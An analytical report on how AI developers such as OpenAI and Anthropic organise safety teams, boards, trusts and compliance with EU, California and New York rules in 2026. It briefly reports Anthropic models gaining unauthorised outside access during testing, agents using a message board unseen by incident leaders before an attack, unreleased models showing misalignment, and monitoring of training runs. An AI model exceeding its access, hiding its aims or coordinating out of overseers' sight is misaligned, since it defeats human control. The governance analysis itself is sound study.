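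OpenAI's ongoing use of compute for safety may be better evidence of its priorities than the two-week pause. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. It requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and for all evaluations with tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6. When research projects had to move to more secure computing environments, OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work first. Superalignment had often lost out to other work when it competed for compute. But this compute mainly makes current models safer to train, and OpenAI could still neglect research on more distant risks.

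Since then, Altman has said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). Two weeks later, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company had withdrawn the planned release of GPT-6.1. The withdrawal is consistent with Altman's statement. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI's own risk specialists had prompted it, but it is unclear whether they did.

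### Anthropic's limited release and its weaker promise

Anthropic made a comparable judgement in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead of putting the model on general sale, the company gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. It said in the model's safety report that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had not required this restriction.

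Anthropic released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called that release "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). General customers therefore waited about two months. Anthropic gave up some sales, though perhaps not many, because offering a large new model to everyone also takes a lot of chips. Chief executive Dario Amodei and Responsible Scaling Officer Jared Kaplan probably had the final say, but Anthropic has published little about how it decided.

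In February 2026, two months before the limited release, Anthropic weakened its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by removing a promise to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. The new version argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Kaplan told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone. Anthropic said it would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on its models' risks.

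There is a good argument for this change. If the most careful company stops for a year, its competitors will probably take its customers and researchers, and less careful people will build the most capable models. A promise that nobody expects the company to keep also gives outsiders false comfort. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause. The condition about leading the race is also hard to apply, because several companies can each believe they are slightly behind.

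Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the revision, told TIME it was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' abilities. He welcomed the public reports but worried that, without fixed limits, danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. A harsher reading is that Anthropic made its promise when keeping it required no sacrifice, and withdrew it once a pause became a real possibility.

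Kaplan's role counts against the hope that a short reporting line will protect risk work. As the officer in charge of following the policy, he publicly defended removing its strictest promise. He may have been right, but his seniority did not keep the promise in place. OpenAI is rewriting its own framework too. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company says that most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Updating old rules is reasonable, but the power to do so also lets a company loosen rules that cost it money.

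In August, the two companies publicly disagreed about pausing. On the 14th, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Anthropic was founded on safety and had kept its risk teams, so many people would have expected it to be the one to pause. Axios noted that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection during testing. Anthropic may have been right that its safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI had worse problems to fix.

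OpenAI's pause is also a small test of Anthropic's argument against stopping alone. OpenAI held back training for two weeks, and its largest run for somewhat longer, but still released a leading model in September. One company can evidently pause briefly and stay competitive, though a year-long pause could still have the effects Anthropic fears.

### Reading the cases together

The table compares the cases by the structure in place and by whether a written rule called for restraint.

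| Case | Structure at the time | Did a written rule call for restraint? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Separate Preparedness team | Not on the published results | Launch went ahead after nine days of testing |
| Hacking test, June 2026 | Separate Preparedness team; security staff on call | None that OpenAI has cited | Test continued |
| Astra, August 2026 | Safety teams inside research | Yes, for a Critical rating | Partial pause; release delayed by weeks |
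| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Senior officer for the safety policy | No, according to Anthropic | Selected organisations only, for about two months |

OpenAI had a separate team in both of the cases where work went ahead, while safety was part of research in the one where the company slowed down. The Hugging Face attack happened in between and would have frightened the company under any structure, so the difference doesn't show that the merger made OpenAI more careful. The Astra case does show that a company can still hold back a model after absorbing its risk teams. It doesn't rule out that absorption makes restraint less likely when there has been no recent disaster.

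Repenning and Sterman's account of preventive work fits the events of summer 2026 fairly well. OpenAI spent little on monitoring its research runs until something went visibly wrong, and then spent heavily. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If the account is right, attention to monitoring will fade after a quiet year or two, and OpenAI's managers will be tempted to cut it. The spending will be better evidence of a lasting change if it continues past that point.

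Both companies also had reasons for caution that had little to do with how they were organised. They were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second attack during that time would have been very expensive. By late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to keep its documents. OpenAI had told the White House about the Astra delay in advance. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought the company was making a genuine effort, but also that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused.

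Better safeguards make a model safer whatever the motive for adding them, but the motive helps predict what a company will do next time. A company that fears lawsuits has a strong reason to prevent another break-in, because a break-in would have an identifiable victim. It has much less reason to delay a model because one of its researchers suspects, but cannot prove, that the model is hiding its aims.

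When companies showed restraint in these cases, it was because of dangerous hacking skills, which they can measure and whose victims are easy to imagine. OpenAI was also thinking about other risks, since Altman said in August that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". But none of these decisions shows what happens when the evidence for a long-term risk is weak and a launch is a week away, which is probably when a long-term risk team most needs influence.

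The public record also leaves out decisions that caused no trouble. In June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology, without a dramatic pause. There may be many similar cases where a researcher raised a problem early and an engineer fixed it the same week. Embedding is supposed to produce that kind of success, so anyone who judges it by public disputes will underestimate how well it works.

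Even the length of a delay is uncertain. Axios reported on 7 August that the timing of Astra's release was unclear, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word that it slipped by several weeks. Models are often late for ordinary technical reasons, and a company can easily present such a delay as caution. An auditor could tell the difference if developers recorded the planned date, the specialists' recommendation and the name of the executive who decided.

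## What boards and trusts can do, and what they have done

Executives seem to have settled most disputes over tests and launches, but directors can replace executives. OpenAI and Anthropic have set up unusual bodies to keep investors from controlling the directors. Such a body could, in principle, insist on a budget for a risk team, hold back a release or remove a chief executive. Most of these powers are now publicly known, but there are few known cases of anyone using them.

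### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a business, and investors in the business had no votes. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied most of the computing, had only minutes of warning. Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The non-profit's rules let them do this without anyone else's agreement.

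Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft offered jobs to him, Greg Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go. Many had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Others, such as Rosie Campbell, feared that a mass move to Microsoft would be worse for safety. Sutskever also signed the letter. Altman was back within days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

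No court overturned the board's decision to remove Altman. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed it and found, according to OpenAI's summary, that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors lost because the staff could leave for Microsoft, which had the chips they needed for their work, and the non-profit would then have kept legal control of a company with hardly any employees.

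This was a poor test of whether a board can stop something dangerous. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that the review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The directors also told employees very little about their reasons. If they had had an alarming test result to show, more employees might have supported them, particularly the safety researchers.

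The directors also had trouble finding out what was happening in the company. Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that the review had found that concerns about product safety were not behind the dismissal, but he did not say whether the directors had been getting accurate information.

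Superalignment lost its direct access to the board once Sutskever was no longer a director. No later head of an OpenAI risk team seems to have had a board seat.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in late May 2024, less than two weeks after Superalignment closed. Its first members were several directors, including Altman, and five senior staff. Three of the staff ran risk work: Aleksander Mądry at Preparedness, Lilian Weng at Safety Systems and John Schulman in alignment.

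In September OpenAI limited the committee to board directors. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and that company leaders would brief it on the tests of major models. The change made the committee more independent of the chief executive, but the risk teams lost their places on it. Whether that was a good exchange depends on who gives the briefings, because a head of Preparedness who presents the results in person can mention a doubt that an executive's summary might leave out.

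The committee gained more formal power in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because they oversee charities in the states where it is registered and based. Their main terms on safety were:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the business.
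- The committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- On questions of safety and security, directors of the business must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business, whose meetings he can observe.

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, said this would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. The attorneys general's terms partly address his concern, because they apply to safety however OpenAI words its mission. The foundation owns 26% of the business but still chooses all of its directors, so Gioino's statement that it "ceded 74% control" describes ownership rather than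 control.

The foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI could make even a conscientious director hesitate to halt a release. Directors do not profit personally from the stake, but it is part of the wealth that funds the foundation's grants, including the $25 billion it has promised for health and AI resilience. If halting a release lowers OpenAI's value, the foundation has less to give away.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 terms are stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but said of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter does not hold both seats. Neither does Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the other board without a vote. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and was later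 one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. The foundation therefore has at least two directors who can judge a technical report on a model for themselves.

Signs of the committee using its power are hard to find. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, citing confidentiality. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any such case since then, and it has not said who decided to slow Astra in August 2026. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to step in and overrule Altman to stop one.

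The committee's silence could be a good sign, because managers who know it can stop a launch may fix problems before it meets. But the committee would also be silent if it approved everything. OpenAI could publish how many models the committee has examined and how often it has asked for changes, which would help distinguish these two cases without revealing anything confidential about the models.

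OpenAI is expected to go public. This should not weaken the foundation's legal control, because its right to appoint directors does not depend on how many shares it owns. But once OpenAI's shares are traded, if the committee stopped a major release, the share price would probably fall the same day, and most employees' savings would fall with it. Managers are already preparing for tougher competition. Axios reports that Brockman is building a leadership team that he hopes will take OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to businesses.

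### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing and exists to let the trust elect directors. The trust received this power in stages. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trust can now elect four of seven. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees, who choose their own successors.

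*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. They could not order Anthropic to give its alignment researchers more compute. They could only advise it to do so, or replace directors with people who would insist on it.

Anthropic's board and trust have a say in one kind of decision about models. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic writes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment and the plans are adequate. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risks that other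 developers' systems pose anyway.

The veto is well placed, because a company under pressure can always point to a less careful competitor, and Anthropic used a similar argument when it withdrew its promise to pause. However, the people who wrote a report are presumably the first to judge whether it "relies heavily" on the argument. No refusal by the trust is publicly known.

### The directors it has chosen

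The trust appears to have elected four directors so far: Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave the trust's choices a majority of the board for the first time. They lost it about a month later, when Kreps resigned in May.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, explains the effect of the vacancy. In early October the seat was still empty, so the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have decided the matter if the board had split along those lines over a release during the summer. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat, and five months is a long time to leave it open. Such a split may never have been likely, though, since directors often agree and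 the trust's directors need not vote as a group.

The trust also had an empty seat in October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All four are distinguished, but none is known for AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

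According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience, because a drug company must prove that a product is safe before selling it. But neither he nor Liddell could easily tell whether a test for hidden aims in a model was any good, so they depend on Anthropic's researchers to explain it, more than Kolter and Christiano depend on OpenAI's.

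### Who could change the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and gave shareholders a way to correct it. In 2023 it said that a large enough majority of them could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but did not publish how large. Three years later loops still could not find the size of that majority, because the charter contained no way to override the trust and the trust agreement was secret. Outsiders had been asking for the agreement for years before Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 with the prospectus for a share sale.

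The listing also introduced two new classes of stock. The seven co-founders jointly hold one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees receive Class E stock, which has votes on a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these as tie-breaking votes when Anthropic was still planning them.

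Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties must agree. Both can be right, since the founders and employees would rarely want the same thing strongly enough to overrule the trustees. But staff can unite quickly, as nearly all of OpenAI's did behind its chief executive over a weekend in November 2023.

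Anthropic has in effect given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used. If trustees made a serious mistake, employees who know the models could help correct it without first threatening to wreck the company. But most employees also own ordinary shares, so in a dispute over an expensive delay, their interests may be closer to the investors' than to the trustees'.

If the founders can't reach a majority on how to use the founders' share, Lichtenberg explains, its votes divide in the same proportions as those of Class A, the stock that the public can buy. A split among the founders would therefore give outside investors real influence for a while. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, the trust will be the strongest power in the company, and the board will divide into three groups elected in different years, so a hostile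 investor could not replace all the elected directors at once.

### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). In the prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that their votes would usually make no difference to the result.

In a letter published with the prospectus, Anthropic's founders kept the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if that put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, notes that their example was the model they had held back because of its hacking ability. But Mowshowitz thinks that in the rest of the document Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it does not plan to slow frontier model development unilaterally. The two readings are compatible if Anthropic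 expects to delay individual models occasionally but to keep competing.

Shareholders in a public benefit corporation can't assume that its directors will put profit first. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk unsuitable, but he offered so much that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests.

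The law lets directors do this but hardly forces them to. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the different interests, and in a listed company they need shares worth at least $2 million or 2% of the total, whichever is less. A large pension fund could easily afford that. Someone harmed by a model cannot sue on this ground without such a stake.

Enforcing the trust agreement is much harder. Sharma found that outside shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them until the case is over. In a company worth about $1.5 trillion, a stake that size would probably cost $100 billion or more. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but if all three were content to let the trust become a formality, almost no outsider could object in court. The high threshold also has a legitimate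 purpose, because it stops investors from harassing the trustees with lawsuits whenever a safety decision costs money.

Sharma also proposes that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic could afford one. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it raised nearly $105 billion from its listing and a private share sale alongside it. Losing a fifth of that quarter's revenue would cost it $3.4 billion, so a safety committee could get a three-month delay without much trouble. A two-year slowdown would be harder, because Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and can afford it only if sales keep growing fast.

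### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

DeepMind's founders tried and failed to get a structure of this kind. They sold the company to Google in 2014, with a promise of an ethics board, and then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that their requests included a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and a council made up mostly of Google's senior executives was to review DeepMind's work.

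DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power by then. Google already owned the company and was covering its losses, which were nearly £480 million in 2019. Anthropic's founders wrote their trust into the charter at a much easier time, when investors were still competing to fund them.

Google DeepMind's safety team has lasted longer than any of OpenAI's long-horizon teams, even though no trust or foundation protects it. If DeepMind had become independent, it would have had to raise money or sell products much sooner. A rich and patient owner may protect researchers better than a clever charter does, but only while the owner stays patient. Such an owner can also make changes without needing outside consent, as Google did when it reorganised in the summer of 2026.

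Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds most of the votes at the company. His shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one, so someone who owned 13% of the company in ten-vote shares would have about 60% of the votes if everyone else held ordinary shares. In 2019 a proposal to give Meta an independent chair failed even though about two-thirds of the votes from outside investors supported it. Elon Musk likewise controls most of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Directors at these companies can ask questions and give advice, but a director who tried to overrule the founder could be voted out at the next shareholders' meeting.

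A founder with that much power could protect a risk team from investors better than any committee. But the protection lasts only while the founder wants it, and Musk has said he does not believe in separate safety departments. Anthropic's founders also have a good deal of power, but the seven of them share it, and the trust chooses most of the board.

### The argument that investors win in the end

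*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, argues that governance structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's tend to drift towards investors' interests. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who in 2017 described how such drift can happen through a takeover.

Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each while it behaves responsibly, and a bidder who plans to cut corners offers $110. Every shareholder would prefer the company to stay responsible. But someone with one share in a thousand knows that their decision will hardly affect the result, so they may as well take the extra $10 a share. If they all reason this way, the bidder gets the company even though they would all have preferred it to stay responsible.

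A bidder can't take over OpenAI or Anthropic this way, because ordinary shares don't carry the right to choose most of the directors. But the companies still need money, chips and skilled staff, and the people who supply these can set conditions without breaking any rules. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft did so in 2023. Investors did so again in late 2024, when they gave OpenAI $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured. According to Gioino, they wanted a more conventional company with no cap on their profits.

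OpenAI originally planned a restructuring that would have taken control from the non-profit, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The final terms gave its safety committee more power than it had before. So drift can be stopped, at least when a public official has the authority to refuse and is paying attention, though it is less clear who will be paying attention in ten years.

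Anthropic's listing gave the founders more votes and the new shareholders almost none, so its recent history does not fit a simple drift towards investors. The company also has more than $100 billion of new money, so it does not need to please anybody to pay next year's bills. But the founders are large investors themselves. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price, and would still have about $4 billion after giving away the 80% they have pledged. Even if they are as public-spirited as they say, they may find it hard to see a costly delay as necessary.

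Drift towards investors may not be so bad for risk research. A pension fund that owns a piece of every large company has good reason to want this research, because it would lose heavily in a catastrophe. But such funds rarely know enough about an unreleased model to press for the research, and their votes would not count for much at Anthropic.

I find the drift argument persuasive as a warning about single decisions but less persuasive as a prediction about legal forms, because OpenAI's non-profit has kept formal control through a failed dismissal and a restructuring.

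### What reaches the directors

Directors cannot use any of these powers on a problem they do not know about. A board meets a few times a year and reads what managers send it, so a risk team's way of reaching the directors may matter more than the powers the directors have.

| Company | Who could act | How a risk team's findings would get there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | The Safety Advisory Group advises executives; company leaders brief the committee |
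| Anthropic | Board's safety and risk committee; trust | Risk Reports, after the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have judged them adequate |
| Google | Alphabet's board | Through the lab's leaders to Sundar Pichai; no direct route is public |
| Meta | Board that Zuckerberg can replace | No direct route is public |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Board that Musk can replace | No direct route is public |

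In every row, the findings seem to pass through someone who is also responsible for finishing models. Most of these people probably pass on bad news honestly, but a summary gets shorter and calmer each time someone rewrites it for a busier reader.

In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, news of the agents' message board did not reach even the leaders in charge of OpenAI's incident response, so it almost certainly did not reach Kolter's committee. The committee had the power to halt a release, but nobody had told it that there was anything to worry about, so more independent directors would not have helped.

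Under a 2024 Anthropic rule, complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to the board, which bypasses the usual managers. But the rule covers only misconduct, and most disagreements about risk don't involve any. For example, a researcher who thinks a test was too weak has no misconduct to report if their manager sincerely thinks the test was fine.

Stokel-Walker also asked Kevin Frazier, director of a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, who at Anthropic makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement that managers defer to the board. Managers could therefore release a model that the directors would have stopped, without breaking a rule, simply because they did not think to ask.

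Directors can fix much of this themselves with little effort. A safety committee could meet the heads of the risk teams several times a year without executives present, ask each of them how much compute they requested and how much they got, and require the company to consult it before closing or merging a team. Such a committee at OpenAI would have learned about the Superalignment team's shortage of compute while there was still time to act.

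Boards also have a legal reason to do so. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that shareholders could sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received reports of listeria in the factories, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety, the company's most important risk. The directors' duty of oversight mainly concerns obeying the law, so it would not cover every worry about a future model, but the ruling might still be relevant to a director of an AI company who has never heard from its risk researchers.

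## Laws and pledges that prescribe internal structure

Delaware law requires directors to have some way of hearing about a company's main risks but lets them design it themselves. Newer rules on AI deal more closely with internal organisation. A European code sets out which responsibilities a developer should assign and to what sort of manager. California requires developers to publish how they govern themselves, and New York will soon do the same. In September 2026, six American companies promised the White House that each would have an internal safety team.

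### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly the large-scale harms that only the most advanced models could cause. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These companies must assess and reduce the risk, but the Act doesn't specify which staff should do it.

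The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind companies either way. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

The full text of the Code's safety and security chapter appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Its eighth commitment covers four responsibilities:

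- **Oversight:** a board committee or another independent body supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps and checks the owners.
- **Assurance:** a head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the whole process is adequate.

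This structure is close to the three lines of defence, with a board committee above them. The strictest wording applies to the monitoring executive, who "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities", such as research and product development.

That wording looks awkward for two of the signatories. OpenAI's safety teams have reported since July 2026 to Mia Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety. At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan has been both chief science officer and the officer in charge of the safety policy. Under the Code, such people can own risks, and this is the preferred arrangement. But each company would also need a monitoring executive with no research or product to deliver. Each may well have named one who doesn't appear on its public organisation chart, since neither chart is complete.

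They could also argue that they don't need one. A company that follows the arrangement above is presumed to have met this part of the Code. Another company can divide the responsibilities differently if that suits its structure, but it would then have to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that it has complied.

The same commitment requires directors and senior executives to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and "computational resources" to the people responsible for systemic risk. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, but the Code requires only that resources be "appropriate" for the risks, and it covers people who manage risks from the company's own models. Superalignment studied systems that nobody had built, so OpenAI could have argued that most of the team's work fell outside the rule.

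The Code does contain one forward-looking duty. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model more dangerous than any they have already made, and explain their assumptions. Making and revising these estimates gives a long-term risk team some recurring work.

Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". Possible signs include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for risk staff to give unbiased assessments, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. These are only examples, so a company can choose which to show.

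The documentation requirements may matter as much as the required roles. A signatory's safety framework must describe who is responsible for what, and each update must include a note of what changed and why. The AI Office receives the framework, so it could have asked OpenAI in August who had taken over each of the Preparedness team's duties and compared the answer with the framework. The public sees less, because companies need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

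### Who signed, and who checks

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). He has a point on internal structure, since the Act never mentions a monitoring executive.

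The duties took effect in August 2025, but enforcement started a year later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, get access to models and order recalls from 2 August 2026. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI split up Preparedness at the end of July, so the Commission could not yet use any of these powers when the decision was made.

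The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the AI Office was ready to use such powers well. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, and to hire faster and pay technical staff more, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. They also noticed that the office's staff constantly had urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and they recommended a separate foresight unit. The regulator seems to have had the same trouble protecting long-term work as the companies it regulates, even though it has no products to sell, which suggests that commercial pressure only partly explains why long-term teams get absorbed.

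### Publication rules in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, takes a lighter approach. Brookings describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. Most of its requirements apply only to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so it is exempt from most of them, even though its only goal is to build a system more capable than any existing one.

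A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, its "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The state's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

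The law lets each company choose its own structure but requires it to follow the one it describes, which gives developers a reason to describe as little as possible. In July 2026, almost seven months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI could rearrange its Preparedness team without changing the formal steps in its framework. A framework that named the team, its head and its minimum staff would have made the change public at once, but no company has to include those details.

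It is also hard to know whether a company follows its own framework. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

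*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how California should implement SB 53, assesses the law more favourably. It argues that policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and government bodies check their claims.

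Yet Ziosi and colleagues think the checking still needs work. They say California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. ARI has a similar complaint, but it concludes that the law is a poor model for the whole country, while the Carnegie group calls it "a critical first step". One of the Carnegie report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead the California study that first proposed the approach and now works at Anthropic, though that doesn't make the report wrong. The report is mainly a guide to carrying out the law, and it doesn't measure whether risk teams have fared better under it.

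New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. Large developers will have to publish a similar framework, covering their internal governance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department already supervises banks, so its staff may be better than most at judging whether a company's risk department works in practice.

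### How staff may report dangers

Laws that rely on tips from employees only work if employees feel able to report. Lawfare connects the whistleblower rules in SB 53 with the 2024 backlash against OpenAI's exit agreements.

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the protections but counts the secure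 channel, the protection for internal reports and the duty to post workers' rights as steps forward.

The quarterly report to directors is probably the most useful of these rules for a risk team, because it lets bad news reach the board without depending on managers. But a report has to concern a serious danger or a breach of the law, so an ordinary disagreement about a test may not qualify. The same may be true under Anthropic's own rule on misconduct.

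Absorbing a risk team could also weaken its members' whistleblower protection. SB 53 covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a company closes the team and gives its members ordinary engineering jobs, some of them may no longer fit that description, even though they know as much about the danger as before. California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported a breach of the law, but they would find it harder to report a danger that breaks no rule.

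SB 53 clearly protects reports to the Attorney General, but it does not clearly protect sharing the same information with an outside evaluator or a journalist. It is unclear whether any of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 had made a protected report.

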